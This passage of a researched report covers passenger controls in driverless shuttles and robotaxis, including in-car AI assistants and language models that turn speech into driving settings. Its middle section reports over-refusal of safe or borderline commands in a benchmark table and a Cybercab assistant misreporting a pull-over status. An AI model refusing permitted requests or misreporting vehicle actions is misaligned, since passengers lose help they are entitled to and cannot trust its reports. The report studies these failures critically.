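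Hard braking is abrupt even at low speed. A vehicle braking at 4 m/s² from 7.1 mph stops in 0.8 seconds, which gives a standing passenger almost no time to grab a rail. That rate may be tolerable for belted passengers in a car, but a shuttle with people standing should brake more gently when a passenger presses the stop. At 1.5 m/s², for example, it would stop in 2.1 seconds over about 3.4 m. Even from 25 km/h, the Las Vegas shuttle's top permitted speed, the gentler rate adds only 10 m to the stopping distance.

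### Shuttles without an attendant

Several shuttle services have since removed the attendant. WeRide, a Chinese developer of self-driving vehicles, announced that driverless eight-passenger shuttles would link a business park with Valence's high-speed rail station in France's Drôme region from 10 March 2025, according to Highways News' *WeRide makes first European fully driverless commercial Robobus deployment*. Computer Weekly's *ASEAN’s first driverless bus service debuts in Singapore* reported that the company also began running a shuttle without a safety operator at a resort in Singapore, after a year of attended trials that began in June 2024.

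The passenger arrangements are clearest in Tampere, Finland, where robot buses on line 301 have run without a safety driver since 24 June 2026, according to IAA Transportation's *Finland deploys fully autonomous robot bus in public transit* (2026). Each bus carries up to 12 people, who must stay seated and belted. Tamminen's *Driverless robot bus* (2026) describes an emergency call system and a continuous audio and video link to remote staff, who can intervene, but does not mention a stop button for passengers. Banning standing lets the bus brake hard with less risk to the people inside, but it also means the bus can carry fewer of them and remote staff have to notice anyone who unbuckles. Their task may get harder, since the project aims to have remote centres monitor several vehicles and three more were due to join the fleet, according to CIVITAS's *Fully automated robot bus in Tampere's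 public transport system*.

Elsewhere the change has been partial or is harder to confirm. Norway approved driverless running in Stavanger in 2026, but only on selected sections of the route, according to Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed*. Karsan, the bus's manufacturer, aimed to start by the third quarter of the year, according to Sustainable Bus' *Norwegian authority approves driverless Karsan e-Atak operation without safety driver*. Keolis planned to start a 2.5 km service in Châteauroux, France, in September 2026. The Connexion's *Self-driving buses to arrive in France in next six months* (2026) described those buses as the country's first, which seems to conflict with WeRide's announcement about the Drôme. Germany's KIRA project, whose vehicles travel at up to 130 km/h, kept a safety driver on board throughout its pilot phase, according to EU Urban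 Mobility Observatory's *KIRA project launches Germany’s first autonomous public transport shuttles* (2025).

### What road vehicles can borrow

The most useful rail practice to copy is braking automatically when staff don't answer a passenger alarm. Zoox describes no such fallback for its pull-over requests, which require staff to speak to the passenger first. Under a rail-style rule, the vehicle would pull over if staff didn't answer within ten seconds. At 50 km/h, it would travel about 140 m in that time, which is acceptable for a carsick passenger but much too far for an emergency stop.

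The two-stage light would also work in a car, where it could flash while the emergency call is connecting and turn steady once a person has answered. EU rules class a train with its alarm switched off as running in a degraded state. A robotaxi whose stop button has failed should be treated similarly and take no new passengers. SkyTrain's second shutdown shows why the stop must also work inside the vehicle when the link to the control centre is down.

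The ban on cancelling a passenger alarm is suitable for driverless cars only on slow streets. Railway signals hold back the trains behind a stopped train, but a car stopped on a motorway has no such protection from the traffic behind it.

A train can run on to the next station because signalling keeps the track clear and the platform is nearly always free. A robotaxi has neither advantage, but a shuttle comes closer because it has a fixed route with known stops. At 20 km/h, with stops 400 m apart, it could reach the next stop in 72 seconds or less. Continuing to the stop would suit a passenger who feels ill or a shuttle surrounded by a hostile crowd, as long as the ADS can choose another place if a van is parked there. It would not suit a fire, because passengers can get out of a shuttle onto the pavement much sooner than train passengers could walk out of a tunnel.

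A metro control room can also stop the trains and cut the power to make the track safer to walk on, but remote staff cannot stop the traffic on a motorway. They can send someone, but that can be slow. On 17 July 2014, SkyTrain had more than 40 attendants and supervisors on duty along known lines, and the first still took 24 minutes to reach a stranded train. A robotaxi operator whose cars are scattered across a city should measure how long its crews take to reach them before it tells passengers to stay inside and wait.

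## Changing the trip by screen or by speech

Robotaxi passengers can change where the vehicle goes, unlike metro passengers, who can raise an alarm but cannot send the train to a different station. Most robotaxi passengers will change a trip long before they need an emergency stop. They make these changes on a phone or cabin screen, and increasingly by talking to an AI assistant.

### From a tap to a new route

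Before the trip changes to a new destination, the operator's software must confirm that the address is inside the service area, and the automated driving system (ADS) must work out whether it can get there and by which roads. The ADS still does all the steering and braking.

An accepted command can still lead to a bad trip. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, reports that one passenger said a 10-minute journey took 70 minutes because the car could not use highways. The ADS was staying within its operating domain, which excluded them. The screen should show the new arrival time and fare before a passenger confirms a change of destination, since someone already on board cannot easily compare the offer with another taxi's.

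Screens can also be slow to use. The researcher Jane Manchun Wong found Waymo's instructions for an unreleased assistant in its phone app's code. According to Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*, asking the car to pull over took three taps on the cabin screen to open the cabin controls, select Pull over and confirm. A spoken request could replace all three taps.

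### What the assistants can do

Waymo's new Ojai vehicles have an assistant based on Gemini, Google's AI model. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) says passengers can use it to adjust the cabin, ask about the journey or the neighbourhood, and request a pull-over. Gemini cannot otherwise affect the car's movement or route, and it has no access to real-time driving data. It runs separately from the Waymo Driver, the company's name for its ADS. This separation is sensible because if Gemini misunderstands a passenger, the worst effect on the driving is an unnecessary pull-over.

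Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes the assistant as "hands-free control", but passengers must press an icon on the screen before they can use it. A passenger who cannot reach the screen therefore cannot ask the car to pull over by voice.

The instructions that Wong published run to more than 1,200 lines and show how Waymo planned to limit the assistant. Its twelve functions covered the lights, music, temperature, fan, location and calls to support staff. If a passenger asked it to go faster or turn, it had to reply that it could not control the Waymo Driver. It sent complaints about the driving to the app's feedback page. A Waymo spokesperson said that some features under test might never reach passengers. Unlike the version in the instructions, the released assistant can request a pull-over.

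Two of the planned rules look unwise. In an emergency, the assistant had to tell the passenger to press the Support button or call 911, although it had a function for calling support itself. An assistant that can call support should do so. The other rule was for nervous passengers. If one said "That seems close", Waymo's sample reply was that its system sees all around the car and aims to keep a safe distance. An assistant without driving data cannot know whether the car is too close to something, so it would be more honest to reply, "I can't see the road. Should I ask the car to pull over, or call someone?"

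Tesla has explained much less. *Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi* (Wilson, 2026) reports that its robotaxis now include Grok @bot, based on the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Tesla has not specified which tasks the assistant performs or how it handles unauthorised voice commands.

Grok's powers in privately owned Teslas are clearer and have grown quickly. According to release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.6.5*, Grok could add and edit destinations but had no other control over the car. Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update* reports that it can now also make phone calls, play music, adjust the climate and open the glovebox. In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI said the company was working on spoken control of the driving itself, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026). That feature would need stricter limits in a robotaxi,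 because a passenger cannot take the wheel if Grok misunderstands, as an owner supervising the car can.

### Turning words into driving settings

Researchers have built systems in which a language model, the kind of AI behind Gemini and Grok, changes how a car drives. The model usually selects a setting, and separate software does the driving.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses only three settings: drive faster, drive more carefully, or stop. A language model restates the passenger's request as one of these for the passenger to confirm. If the passenger confirms, the model sends the number 0, 1 or 2 to a controller that learned to drive by trial and error.

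Limiting the model to three settings is a strong safeguard. A passenger cannot talk the car into running a red light, because no setting corresponds to that request. But the researchers' prompt makes the model fit every request into one of the three settings and forbids it to offer alternatives. The model might therefore treat "Are we nearly there?" as a request to drive faster. It needs a fourth option, "none of these", for requests that don't match a setting.

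*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a language model adjusts the settings of a conventional controller. The controller plans a short distance ahead and chooses a movement within fixed limits, which apply whatever the language model outputs. The researchers tested the system on a scaled-down robotic car.

Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, tested spoken commands in a full-size car with a human driver ready to take over. Giving the system a memory of each person's preferences reduced takeovers by up to 65%. A robotaxi passenger has no driver to take over if the system misinterprets a command.

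*Jev with Foresight* (2026) provides the most useful recent figures on unsafe requests. It presents Jev, a system trained on nearly 30,000 episodes of simulated and recorded traffic, and compares Jev's understanding of commands with that of three general language models. In the table, "blocked" means that the model refused the command or asked for clarification.

| | Jev | GPT-6 luna | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3 8B |
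|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe commands blocked (of 23) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Safe commands blocked (of 105) | 0% | 4.1% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Borderline commands refused (of 10) | 0% | 37% | 20% | 0% |
| Answers that changed when researchers repeated the command | 0% | 8.7% | 0.7% | Not given |
| Median delay | 0.14 s | 1.49 s | 0.77 s | 0.80 s |

Llama-3 let three unsafe commands through. The perfect scores don't rule out rare failures, because 23 commands are too small a sample. A model that let through one unsafe command in ten would still have about a 9% chance of blocking all 23. The ADS therefore has to enforce speed limits and traffic law itself, however well the language model performs.

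The delays matter little for a change of driving style. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 21 m in 1.49 seconds. The inconsistent answers are a bigger problem, because passengers cannot learn how to use a system if the same request works one day and fails the next.

### One request from speech to action

Suppose a passenger says, "Slower, I feel sick." A careful design, with invented settings, could handle the request as follows.

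1. The microphone nearest her seat picks up the words, and speech recognition turns them into text.
2. The language model chooses from a fixed list: drive more gently, return to normal, pull over, change destination, call staff, or none of these. It selects "drive more gently" and notes that she mentioned illness.
3. Ordinary software, with no language model in it, checks that the request is on the list and that a passenger in her seat may make it.
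4. The ADS takes bends 20% more slowly where traffic allows and halves its usual acceleration. It keeps its full braking power for emergencies.
5. The ADS reports the settings it is now using. From that report, the cabin speakers announce, "Driving more gently. Arriving one minute later."
6. The assistant asks whether she would like to stop or speak to someone.

Slowing down in bends should help because sideways acceleration is *v*²/*r*, where *v* is the speed and *r* is the radius of the bend. Taking a bend 20% more slowly therefore reduces sideways acceleration by 36%. In a bend with a 30 m radius, slowing from 30 to 24 km/h reduces it from 2.3 to 1.5 m/s².

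Unlike *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, this design acts without asking the passenger to confirm. Driving gently by mistake delays the trip by a few seconds, and the passenger can undo it. A wrong destination wastes more time, so the assistant should confirm the address first. If the passenger asks to stop, the car should start looking for a place at once and let her cancel, because at 50 km/h it would travel another 56 m during a four-second question and answer.

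### Errors to guard against

| Error | Example | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | "Fourth Street" becomes "Forest Street" | Show the address on a map and read it out before changing the route |
| Wrong rider | A child, or a voice on somebody's speakerphone, redirects the car | Identify the seat. Let anyone ask for a gentler ride or a pull-over, but have the person who booked confirm a new destination |
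| Illegal instruction | "Go through the light, nobody's coming" | Offer no setting that breaks the law, and have the ADS check every request |
| False report | The assistant announces a pull-over, but the request never reached the ADS | Base every announcement on a report from the ADS |
| Emergency phrased as ordinary talk | "Could we stop somewhere? My arm's gone numb" | Request a pull-over and call staff, even if the meaning is uncertain |

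The word "stop" is particularly easy to misinterpret. In the instructions that Wong published, "stop" on its own was one of the phrases that ended the conversation, and the scripted reply told the passenger how to close the assistant. A separate rule covered requests such as "can you stop here?" A passenger who shouted "Stop!" as the car approached floodwater might therefore have received directions to a microphone button. The assistant should treat "stop" as a request to stop the car. If the passenger only wanted quiet, the car would start to pull over unnecessarily, but the passenger could cancel that.

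Under the same instructions, if a passenger made the same unsupported request three times, the assistant would suggest talking about something else or using the Support button. That is reasonable for a request such as ordering pizza, but a passenger who asks three times to get out may be in trouble, and the assistant should call staff.

Waymo anticipated false reports by its assistant, which was not to claim that the cabin lights were on if the function for turning them on failed. This rule is far more important for a pull-over, and an assistant in a Cybercab has already misreported the status of one. A display can let passengers check what the assistant tells them. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the latest version of Tesla's driving software for owners shows where the car plans to turn or park. With a similar display, a robotaxi passenger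 could see whether the car was really planning to pull over.

### Choosing a driving style

Owners using Tesla's supervised driving software can choose between the Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry profiles. The more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.20.6.3*. The choice is easier to defend than it would be in a robotaxi because the owner supervises the car and remains responsible for it.

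A robotaxi should let passengers choose a gentler ride than normal but not a more aggressive one. A gentler ride mainly delays the people in the car, who arrive 50 seconds later if the average speed on a 5 km trip drops from 40 to 36 km/h. A faster ride puts other people at risk, including pedestrians who had no say in the setting. A car travelling at 25 mph has 56% more kinetic energy than at 20 mph.

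If two passengers disagree, the gentler setting should apply, because a minute's delay is usually easier to bear than nausea. The ADS still needs to set a minimum speed, since a car that drives too slowly on a fast road can endanger the people behind it.

### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) explores letting passengers decide whom a self-driving car should protect when it cannot avoid a serious crash. The paper's imaginary knob has an altruist setting that favours people outside the car, an impartial setting that counts everyone equally, and an egoist setting that favours the passengers.

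Part of the argument is legal. The law may excuse a driver who harms someone else to save their own life, because they acted out of necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance, while in no danger, has a weaker claim to that excuse. The knob lets a person whose life is at stake make the decision instead of the programmer.

Some invented figures show what the knob would change. If the car stays in its lane, a pedestrian has a 30% chance of dying and the passenger a 1% chance. If it swerves, the pedestrian's chance falls to 2% and the passenger's rises to 20%. Let *w* be the weight the car gives to the passenger's life relative to the pedestrian's. The car swerves if

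2 + 20*w* < 30 + *w*, which means *w* < 28/19, or about 1.5.

On the impartial setting, *w* is 1 and the car swerves. If the passenger counts their own life as worth two pedestrians' lives, the car stays in its lane.

Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars*, objected that this freedom creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. If people face this situation once as a passenger and once as a pedestrian, each person's two risks add up to 22 percentage points when everyone chooses the impartial setting and 31 when everyone chooses egoism. But choosing egoism cuts a person's own risk as a passenger by 19 points, whatever the others do. They therefore argued for a mandatory setting that minimises total harm.

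People who never ride in these cars fare worse in this calculation, because they bear the added risk and have no control to adjust. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved in creating them.

A defender of the knob could reply that a mandatory setting imposes one disputed moral view on everybody. People might also refuse to ride in a car that could sacrifice them, which would lead to more deaths if the car were safer than a human driver. These are serious objections to a particular mandatory rule, but they do little to justify letting each passenger decide how much a stranger's life counts.

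The knob is especially unsuitable for robotaxis. Two passengers may want different settings, and a guest may not know what the account holder chose. After a fatal crash, a record that the passenger had selected "egoist" could shift blame onto someone who had no control over the driving. In the fraction of a second before a crash, the ADS is also unlikely to have reliable estimates of who will die. The operator should apply one impartial rule to every ride, publish it and take responsibility for it.

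## Calling for help and getting out

Once a vehicle has stopped, or its passengers no longer trust it, they need to be able to talk to someone and get out. Changing the destination or making the ride gentler is of little use to them by then. A passenger stranded on a motorway may be able to open the door but not know whether it is safe to step out. A remote helper who can see the traffic on camera can tell them, but can't pull an injured person from a seat.

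### From the button to a voice

Passengers can start an emergency call with a button, a screen or a phone app. A Waymo spokesperson told Jalopnik that a passenger who contacts 911 through the app also alerts Rider Support, the staff who talk to passengers. Waymo told the California regulator in January 2026 that Rider Support also contacts passengers when the software detects an interruption to the trip. In December 2025 a woman on her way to hospital gave birth in the back of a Waymo in San Francisco. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called the cabin and contacted 911, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*.

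The call then joins a queue. The regulator asked Waymo what a reasonable wait would be and whether emergencies needed a different standard. Waymo opposed any required standard because staffing and response times vary as a fleet grows. It said companies should instead describe the response times they expect in their safety plans. It also said it saw no sign that customers generally waited too long, although a power cut in San Francisco had overwhelmed its support line six weeks earlier.

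An operator should set its own limit on how long a call for help can go unanswered, even if no regulator does. Emergency calls need a separate queue from routine questions, and if no one answers within ten seconds, the car should offer to connect the passenger directly to 911.

The person who answers may not be able to see the passenger. Motional, which is developing robotaxis in Las Vegas, gives its remote assistants feeds from the outside cameras and sensors, but no picture or sound from the cabin. Zoox's remote assistants can see and hear what the automated driving system (ADS) detects, and can see what it plans to do next. Tesla's remote assistants talk to passengers over two-way audio. If one employee guides the car and another talks to the passenger, the operator has to connect them quickly. Otherwise, a passenger who reports a man on the bonnet may be talking to someone who cannot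 help the car get away.

Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, designed a touchscreen for remote operators and tested the prototype with 14 experienced operators. Operators join without knowing what led to the problem, so a bar at the top of the screen shows the road situation and whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver has control. They also want operators to be able to contact passengers, send a field team and book another vehicle. Passengers would benefit from the same display of who has control, since many will assume that the person speaking to them is driving.

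### What remote staff can do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. The table draws on letters from Aurora, Waymo, Tesla and four other companies (2026) and on further answers in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table leaves out Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, and Nuro, which supplies driving systems to other companies.

| Company | Where remote staff work | What they can do to the vehicle | One-way delay on the link |
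|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Answer its questions and suggest a path. US specialists can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Change its path or destination, nudge it forwards or backwards, lock or unlock doors, reboot systems and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
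| Zoox | Several US centres | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Approve or suggest a path, or direct it to move or stop | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms typically, 500 ms at worst |

Markey's office treats these delays as a safety risk. They matter a great deal for remote driving, because a car at 10 mph travels 1.3 m in 300 ms. They make little difference to a passenger who wants help, since Waymo's typical wait is up to a minute, 240 times the delay on its slower link.

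All the companies told Markey that their vehicles reject unsafe advice, but that safeguard can fail. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The remote assistant's screen therefore has to show the scene clearly enough for a person to answer correctly.

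Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Two weeks later the company declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. The ratio is a poor guide to how passengers' calls are handled, because these assistants mainly respond to queries from the cars, usually within seconds. Waymo's letter gives no staffing figure for Rider Support. None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene.

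The industry's latest guidance on these jobs is SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), published on 25 August. It covers the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants, and the human factors that affect their performance. Company practice varies. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days, Waymo recertifies its staff every six months, and May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Talking to passengers is a different job, and operators need to train staff separately for it. These staff have to recognise a stroke from slurred speech, calm a frightened teenager, and notice when a caller cannot speak freely.

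### When police or fire crews take over

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the city's firefighters move a robotaxi that is in their way. They try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company cannot reposition the car remotely, it may release control to the firefighters, who move it themselves.

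Each step takes time, and the procedure differs between companies. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants a single standard for immobilising vehicles, opening doors and reaching remote staff, according to Transport Topics. He said a crew with a four-minute response time cannot look up which model it is facing.

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and fit each driverless vehicle with a two-way voice device, according to the California Legislature. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced rules that also require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. That limit does not cover passengers' calls.

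Passengers need to know when control of the car changes. A short announcement, such as "A firefighter is now moving this car", would stop them from pressing the emergency stop or climbing out at the wrong moment. The ADS must stay off until the crew hands the car back, so the car cannot drive away while a paramedic is leaning in.

### Doors

A car door has to stay shut at 50 km/h but open at once in a fire. The usual rule of locking it while the car moves and releasing it at standstill is too simple for a robotaxi, because the inside and outside handles protect people from different dangers. The settings below are a suggested default.

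| Situation | Inside handle | Outside handle |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | An ordinary pull does nothing. An emergency release needs two separate actions | Locked |
| Stopped beside traffic | The first pull gives a warning, the second opens the door | Locked |
| Stopped with a hostile person outside | Works as normal | Locked until staff open it for police |
| Stopped after a crash or with smoke in the cabin | Opens on the first pull | Unlocked, so that rescuers can get in |
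| No electrical power | A mechanical release opens the door | Rescuers have a method that needs no power |

Remote staff should be able to unlock a door for someone with a broken wrist, but never to disable the inside handle of a stopped car. Tesla's remote staff can lock doors as well as unlock them, and the company does not say in its letter whether a remote lock disables the inside handle. If it does, a mistake or a hacker could trap passengers.

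Every door needs its own mechanical release, in plain view and marked so that a stranger can find it in the dark. The Model Y's hidden cord does not meet this standard, and Zoox's two handles for four seats meet it only partly. A vehicle can comply with EU rules on doors and emergency calls and still confuse its passengers.

A conventional child lock disables a rear door's inside handle until someone resets a switch on the door's edge. That works in a family car, but in a robotaxi it would leave the next adult in the back seat unable to get out. A better system would set the lock for one trip, at the request of the adult travelling with the child, and release it automatically after a crash, a smoke alarm or a loss of power. Older children don't need the lock. Waymo's Phoenix service lets teenagers aged 14 to 17 ride without an adult, and they mainly need to know which side to get out on.

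The car's sensors cover the traffic behind, so it can help every passenger judge when to get out. If a passenger takes four seconds to open the door and get clear, a car approaching at 50 km/h covers 56 m in that time, one at 100 km/h covers 111 m, and a cyclist at 20 km/h covers 22 m. When anything is due to arrive within those four seconds, a red light by the handle and a spoken "Wait, bicycle" would warn the passenger to pause. The second pull of the handle should still open the door, since the sensors cannot detect how dangerous it is to stay inside.

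On a motorway, a four-second gap in traffic may never come. If the car has stopped next to a hard shoulder, passengers should usually leave on that side and stand behind the barrier. In a middle lane, they are probably safer belted in with the hazard lights on until police close the road. Another vehicle may still hit the car from behind, and passengers should get out if there is fire or smoke.

### After a crash

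A car's actions in the first seconds after a crash can prevent further injuries and a second collision. SAE International's 2025 best practice on post-crash behaviour divides a crash into five stages and focuses on these first seconds. It recommends how the vehicle should make decisions and how developers should evaluate them.

Companies differ on what a car should do after a collision. Waymo says in its letter that an alert should reach remote staff about 100 ms after the collision, and that the car is designed to pull over whether or not they confirm it. Tesla designed the Model Y to stop in its lane. Pulling over gets passengers out of traffic, but it could drag a pedestrian or motorcyclist trapped under the car. It is safer for the car to stop, check around and beneath itself, and move to the roadside only when the sensors or a person watching the cameras can rule out a trapped victim.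 Otherwise, it should stay where it is with its hazard lights on.

The car should start a call automatically, turn on the cabin lights and release the doors. Waymo's US-based Event Response Team handles collisions, which includes communicating with the rider and police and arranging towing.

### Passengers harassed from outside

In September 2024, a woman named Amina was riding in a Waymo in San Francisco when a man stepped in front of the car and demanded her phone number. A second man joined him, and the car stayed where it was. She called support, and the operator told her that staff had seen the men through the cameras, Jalopnik reported. The men left after a few minutes. Amina said she had felt "powerless".

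The operator could see clearly but could do little to help. An automated driving system (ADS) should never drive at a person, and a remote assistant cannot override that by suggesting a path. Neither kind of stop would have helped the passenger, and changing the destination helps only if the car can move.

A helper could still keep the outside handles locked, call the police with the car's position, and speak to the men through the outside speaker, all at the same time. Saying "You are on camera and the police are coming" may make them leave. It can also look for a way to reverse or turn, which a cautious ADS may not try by itself when someone is standing in front of the car. Once the car is free, it should head for a busy, well-lit place or a police station. If the men are following, taking the passenger home would show them where she lives.

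Harassers can block any car that reliably stops for pedestrians, but the car still has to stop. The operator can shorten the ordeal by calling the cabin when someone stays in front of an occupied car for, say, 15 seconds. If the person is only waiting for a friend, the false alarm would lead to no more than a short conversation.

### Passengers who do not wake up

Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics. About 3% of such calls ended with the passenger going to hospital. Austin officials put San Francisco's total for 2025 at 250. Remote staff first try to wake the passenger over the speakers and check the cabin camera. If nobody responds, company protocols often require a call to 911. When staff cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack.

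By the calculation used earlier for the stop button, even if only 3% of calls for help are justified, calling is worthwhile if helping a sick passenger does at least 32 times as much good as a wasted visit does harm. That is very likely true when the passenger may be dying. But the city pays for the wasted visits, while the company saves the cost of a driver. Transport Topics quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, as saying that local governments are "massively subsidizing" the technology.

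Operators can reduce the number of emergency calls without ignoring anyone. The car could start waking passengers a minute before arrival, using brighter lights, a loud chime and a vibrating seat as well as a voice. Dispatchers most need to know whether a passenger is breathing normally, which a sensor could measure. If the operator's own staff can arrive within a few minutes, they could shake the shoulder of a passenger who is breathing normally. Someone who still doesn't wake may have taken an overdose, so the ambulance should not be cancelled just because the passenger is breathing normally.

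Delay is a more serious problem than wasted visits. Ditto Kasendar's six-minute trip had ended nearly an hour before the firefighters woke him. If his heart had stopped, they would have come far too late. Operators should therefore require staff to call for help if nobody in the cabin has moved or spoken within a set time after arrival, perhaps three minutes.

### When every car calls at once

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 pm requests began arriving faster than staff could handle them, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at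 about 5:55 pm.

Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA's summary incorrectly reports these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on, but people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. When the regulator asked whether anyone had been on board, Waymo described its general instructions for getting out and gave no number.

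Michele Riva, one of the passengers, was a minute from his destination when his car stopped at a crowded junction without explanation. According to Bloomberg News' *Waymos Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), he tried to reach support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked home. For a healthy adult on a city street, getting out was a good alternative to reaching support.

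The emergency services also struggled to get through. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one employee spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, according to SFMTA. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Requests from the cars, the passengers and the city all overloaded Waymo's staff that evening. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the company on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls during another emergency and got no effective response.

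A Waymo manager told supervisors that the company had kept trips running at first because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. This was a reasonable aim, because ending every trip at once would have put passengers out on dark streets. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark junctions without asking for help. This is better than hiring more people to answer calls, but it addresses only one cause of them. Waymo also sent the state regulator its procedures for rider safety during operational disruptions, as a supplement to the safety plan approved in August, according to CPUC (2026).

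The failure in Wuhan was worse for passengers. Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping on roads across the city, including an expressway, at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). There were minor collisions but no injuries. Police blamed a "system failure". GDN Online reported that at least 100 cars were affected, and that a traffic officer said passengers could open the doors but some hesitated because of heavy traffic.

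A man surnamed Lu spent nearly two hours in a robotaxi on the Third Ring Road, with lorries speeding past on both sides. He called repeatedly from the rear screen, but the system disconnected each call, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Lu could open the door but could not get out safely, so he had to rely on calling for help. A reporter quoted by ForkLog (2026) found that another passenger needed 30 minutes to reach customer service. China later suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

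Extra staff cannot solve this. Suppose 300 passengers call at once, 30 staff answer, and each call takes four minutes. The last callers wait 36 minutes, and with twice the staff they still wait 16. A better system would play a recorded message in every cabin and ask on the screen, "Are you in danger?" If 15 passengers say yes, staff can take all their calls immediately. The message and the question must be stored in the car, because its link to the company may have failed. The call button should also be able to reach the public emergency number over an ordinary phone network, without going through the operator's servers.

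The operator should send crews and police to the fastest roads first, even if passengers on quiet streets called earlier. Remote staff can rank the cars by speed limit and lane without speaking to anyone.

### Cameras and microphones in the cabin

Nearly every kind of help described here works better if staff can see and hear inside the cabin. A camera can show that a silent passenger is asleep, that a caller is under threat, or that nobody has got out of a burning car. Waymo also argues that monitoring may discourage bad behaviour when strangers share a ride. It concedes that nobody knows how much a human driver deters such behaviour, and it gives no measurement of the effect of cameras.

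The same camera records people kissing, crying, and discussing their health or their employer. According to Transport Topics, Waymo's support staff can use cabin footage to check for mess, broken rules, and unusual activity. Passengers may accept being watched during an emergency but object to a stranger inspecting them over a spilled drink. Markey's office warned that when remote assistance staff work abroad, foreign laws may apply instead of US data-protection requirements.

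Tesla describes a narrower policy in its letter. The company says it encrypts or de-identifies stored vehicle data, which can be accessed only if there is a safety-critical event, the user consents or the law requires it. Motional gives its remote assistants no access to the cabin, which protects privacy but prevents them from checking on a passenger who has gone quiet.

A good compromise is to let software in the car check for smoke, unfastened belts and passengers who do not move, and to connect staff to the camera and microphone only after an emergency call, an emergency stop, a crash, or a passenger staying in the seat after arrival. A light would normally show that someone is watching. It has to stay off when a passenger silently calls for help, because the light would alert an attacker, so the operator should explain that exception before the ride.

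No passenger should be able to switch the camera off during a shared ride, since an attacker would do so before an assault. Deleting recordings as soon as a ride ends would also lose evidence, because a victim may not report an assault until days later. The operator could keep encrypted footage for a week or two, open it only after a report or a trigger, and log the name of everyone who views it. To check for mess, staff need only a still picture of the cabin after everyone has left.

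## Controls for blind, deaf and cognitively disabled passengers

An emergency call is useful only to a passenger who can find the button, understand the reply and explain the problem. A blind passenger may not find the button, a deaf one may not hear the reply, and one with dementia may forget why they called.

To oversee a ride, a passenger must know what the vehicle is doing, judge whether it is wrong, and act. The table shows which of these steps each disability interferes with and what can compensate.

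| Passenger | Knowing | Judging | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind or low vision | Feels the car brake but cannot see why. Speech can give the cause | Cannot check a spoken reason against the road. A person with access to the car's cameras can | Cannot find a button on flat glass. Raised buttons, voice commands and a phone's screen reader can replace it |
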